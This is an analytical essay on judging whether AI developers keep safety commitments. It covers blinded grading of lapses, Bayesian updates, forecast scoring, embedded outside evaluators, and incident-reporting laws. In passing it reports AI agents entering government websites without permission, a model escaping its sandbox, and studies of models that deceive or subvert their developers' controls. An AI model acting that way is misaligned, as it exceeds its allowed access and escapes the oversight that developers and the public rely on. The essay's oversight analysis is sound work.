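An editor who does no grading rewrites each entry to a fixed template. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal might become: "Developer C's agent got past the access controls on a public body's website. Developer C documented this by day 54 and told the public body on day 83." The entry should say what the agent could have reached, but leave out the country, the prime minister's anger and what the agent happened to find.

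At least two coders grade the entry independently. The editor mixes in cases where a developer kept its promise, so coders can't assume every entry describes a failure. This step guards against outcome bias and against the coders' opinions of particular companies. It also limits the effect of an imagined catastrophe, since a coder who believes one company will cause a disaster doesn't know which entries are about that company. A coder who expects disaster from every AI company will still grade harshly, but the harshness will apply to all of them.

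Blinding also removes useful context. Ignoring a problem after two warnings is worse than missing it once, but coders will know about the warnings only if the template includes them. The editor knows the names and could slant the wording, so the assessors should publish the original entries beside the edited ones after grading.

### Write down rival explanations

After the grading, assessors who have the whole file write down two or three explanations for the lapse. This works against people's habit of stopping at the first explanation that fits.

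Anthropic's sentence in August has at least three possible explanations. The company may have been giving its honest best estimate, simplifying a technical passage for the public, or trying to avoid announcing that it was close to a threshold. The private central estimate, just below two, supports the first explanation, while the omission of uncertainty from the public sentence is consistent with either of the others. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is a good criticism of the sentence, but it doesn't show why Anthropic wrote it, though earlier drafts with comments might.

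The exercise takes time, and a company's press office can use the explanations as excuses. Assessors should therefore list an explanation only if they can name evidence that would count against it.

### Update the estimate

The assessors can now work out how much the lapse should change their estimate that the developer will break a costly commitment. Suppose they start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If blind coding has shown that this kind of lapse is twice as common among developers who go on to break such commitments, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 9, which raises the estimate to about 18 percent.

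If the assessors instead take a ratio of 9 from coders who knew the outcomes, like the inflated ratio in the example of the 200 firms, the odds become 9 to 9 and the estimate rises to 50 percent, even though the developer did the same thing in both cases.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies. The high-risk label for truck and bus companies had a ratio between 1.35 and 2.2, which makes 2 a more believable starting point than 9 for an ordinary lapse, but trucking is a distant comparison. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and ratios from 1 to 4 would give 10 to 31 percent.

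Several lapses can justify a much higher estimate, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Three independent lapses with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 8 and bring the estimate to 47 percent. If all three happened because one team was short of staff that month, they are little more evidence than a single lapse, and the estimate should stay closer to 18 percent. Five news stories about the same lapse should also be counted as one lapse.

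### Date the forecast and score it

An estimate that a developer is "18 percent likely to break a commitment" needs a date and a condition before it can be checked against what happens. A forecaster could write that if Developer C meets its published threshold before the end of 2027, there is an 18 percent chance that it won't take the steps its policy requires within 30 days. If the developer doesn't meet the threshold in time, the forecast is void.

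The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 18 percent forecast that Developer C will break its commitment scores 0.18², or about 0.03, if the developer keeps the commitment, and 0.82², or about 0.67, if it breaks it. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best average over many forecasts by stating the probabilities they believe rather than exaggerating them.

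Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, shows why it helps to write forecasts down as numbers. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed that by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. They had reached 94 percent by September. Without the written figures, many of these forecasters would probably remember having expected something closer to what happened.

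Todd's exercise covered how fast AI would advance, not whether companies would keep their word. It suggests that forecasts of companies' conduct could also reveal a shared error, but it can't show whether forecasters would trust the companies too much or too little. Forecasting also takes effort, and a company's own staff may be reluctant to estimate how likely their employer is to keep its word.

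### Which events count as tests?

The relevant outcome for scoring the forecasts is what a developer does when its own policy or promise requires it to delay, spend or give up something substantial. Several events in 2026 come close to this, but each is hard to score.

| Event in 2026 | What the developer gave up | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses frontier training | Training time | A kept commitment only if an existing rule required the pause |
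| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Eleven days of training | The same, and the pause came under heavy public pressure |
| 28 September: OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Time on the market | OpenAI judged for itself whether the model was safe enough |
| September to November: OpenAI carries out its promise of outside access | Some secrecy | Critics and OpenAI disagree about how much of it the company has kept |
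| November: Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Nothing, by the statement alone | The test is what Anthropic does next |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause followed the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a threshold were reached in a month without such events, when only its own staff knew.

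OpenAI also promised during the September pause that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That promise is easier to assess. The company has since reported that its frontier training runs without live internet access, which is an additional safeguard. An embedded evaluator could check whether that safeguard was in place on 1 October.

Anthropic's threshold shows why the forecast has to specify who decides whether it came true. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that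 models from mid-July had already met the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, replied that Anthropic already seemed to have met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

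The date of this event could be anywhere from July to November, and better measurement might not settle it. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but Brinsa notes that its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. A forecast about what Anthropic does within 30 days of "meeting the threshold" would be useless unless it specified whose date to use. Companies can also get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors, so the amended filing may reflect securities law as much as Anthropic's candour on safety.

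### Why so few cases can't settle much

With a handful of events, luck can easily decide which forecaster looks better. Suppose developers break 18 percent of their costly commitments, and one forecaster always predicts 18 percent while another always predicts 50. After five tests, the second forecaster will have the better Brier score about 22 percent of the time. It takes around 20 tests to bring that down to about 5 percent, and no developer has publicly faced close to that many.

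Estimating a likelihood ratio is harder still, because it requires knowing how common small lapses were among developers who broke costly commitments. If assessors can't agree on a single clear breach, they have no developers to put in that group. The events in the table also aren't independent, since four of the five involve one company over about four months, during a wave of incidents that pushed the whole industry to slow down.

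For the next few years, then, the ratio in the update will mostly be a judgment informed by other industries. The scores are good enough to identify a forecaster who is wildly wrong, but not to settle whether a lapse deserves a ratio of 2 or 3.

### What evaluators can see and publish

A log like this depends on people who can look inside the companies, and by late 2026 a few could. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the team's six members publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

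That is a clear improvement on the older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, though it made no redactions.

Redaction can still remove most of the evidence a reader would need to make their own assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had been made and which conclusions they affected. An outside assessor can therefore record METR's conclusions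 but can't check them against the redacted evidence.

OpenAI announced its own programme, with four outside groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is due to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally during training. The other two groups have published their terms in some detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
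|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception? |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
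| Other limits on publishing | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the group may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |

The last row matters most for a log. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". With that explanation, an assessor can tell whether a blank in the log means that the evaluators found nothing or that they couldn't look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so at least one body outside management will see what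 is withheld from the public.

The programme also tests Sam Altman's promise, made in September, that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet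 for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Blind coders would probably grade this as a specific public promise that the developer has so far kept only in part. Their grade should not depend on whether Apollo later finds something alarming. But the promise had no deadline, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment for early 2027. A dated forecast about the terms of that assessment would be more useful than arguing now about whether Altman has broken his word.

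Safety cases could also help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has begun writing them, and Transluce will be able to read some of the documentation. If the company dates a safety case and keeps the original, there will be a record of what the company believed before anyone knew the result.

METR showed how to use such a record in its review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it judged Anthropic's argument separately, writing that the evidence presented was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. When Anthropic planned changes in response, METR published an updated review alongside the original instead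 of replacing it.

### Reporting laws that depend on harm

Governments have started to require incident reports, but their definitions of an incident still depend partly on outcomes. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require that someone has already been harmed. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

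The law may therefore not cover an agent that breaks into a public website and hurts nobody, so these reports will leave out many harmless lapses, as inquiry reports do. The state also plans to publish only anonymised totals, which protects companies but prevents readers from linking a developer's lapses to its later conduct.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets its reporting deadlines by the consequences of an incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It makes sense for an emergency service to hear about the worst events first, but a regulator trying to learn which lapses matter would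 also want reports of near misses, with a deadline that runs from the discovery of the conduct. The cybersecurity deadline comes closest to this, because a breach can count as serious before anyone has worked out what the intruder did with the data.

### Can anyone be blind to a famous company?

Coders who follow the news will recognise many entries no matter what the editor removes. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an incident involving an agent and a murder website is hard to disguise. The editor can ask coders to guess the developer after they grade each entry. If the log covers five companies and the blinding works, about 20 percent of guesses should be right. If 60 percent are right, the assessors can compare the grades of recognised and unrecognised entries to see whether recognition made coders harsher.

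Coders who know little about the industry, such as aviation or hospital safety investigators, would recognise fewer cases but would need more help to judge the technical risk. Grading a lapse on the day of its discovery helps whoever the coder is, because coders can't know consequences that nobody knows yet. Fixed criteria also give some protection against bias when a coder recognises the company, since the coder still has to name the rule.

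### Acting before the evidence is in

It would be foolish to wait for 20 scored forecasts before restraining a company that might cause irreversible harm, because the harm may happen before the scores are reliable. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled strengthens this objection, since the consequences of a lapse could come sooner, while the log is still nearly empty.

But only the estimate needs to be free of alarm, not the decision based on it. A regulator can reasonably impose strict oversight on a developer that will probably keep its word, just as an engineer tests a valve that will probably work. To decide, the regulator can weigh the burden of oversight against the expected harm, as in the legal test for negligence.

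Suppose a broken commitment would do harm worth 100 units, and permanent outside inspectors would prevent half of that harm at a cost of 1 unit. Inspectors are worth having if the chance of a breach is above 2 percent. The assessors already put that chance at 10 percent before the lapse, so they can justify inspection without citing the lapse or arguing about its likelihood ratio.

A ban on training new models might also prevent half of the harm but cost 15 units, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were above 30 percent. Here the bias changes the decision, because the blind-coded lapse gives 18 percent and the inflated one gives 50. If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the ban would be worthwhile above 3 percent, and the bias would again not affect the decision.

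People who fear an irreversible catastrophe therefore have little reason to exaggerate what a small lapse predicts. Their case for strict measures depends mainly on how large the harm would be and how well the measures would work. Critics can challenge either point, and can also point out that a ban might shift development to companies that disclose less. A careful estimate of the developer's reliability matters most for measures whose benefits and drawbacks are nearly equal.
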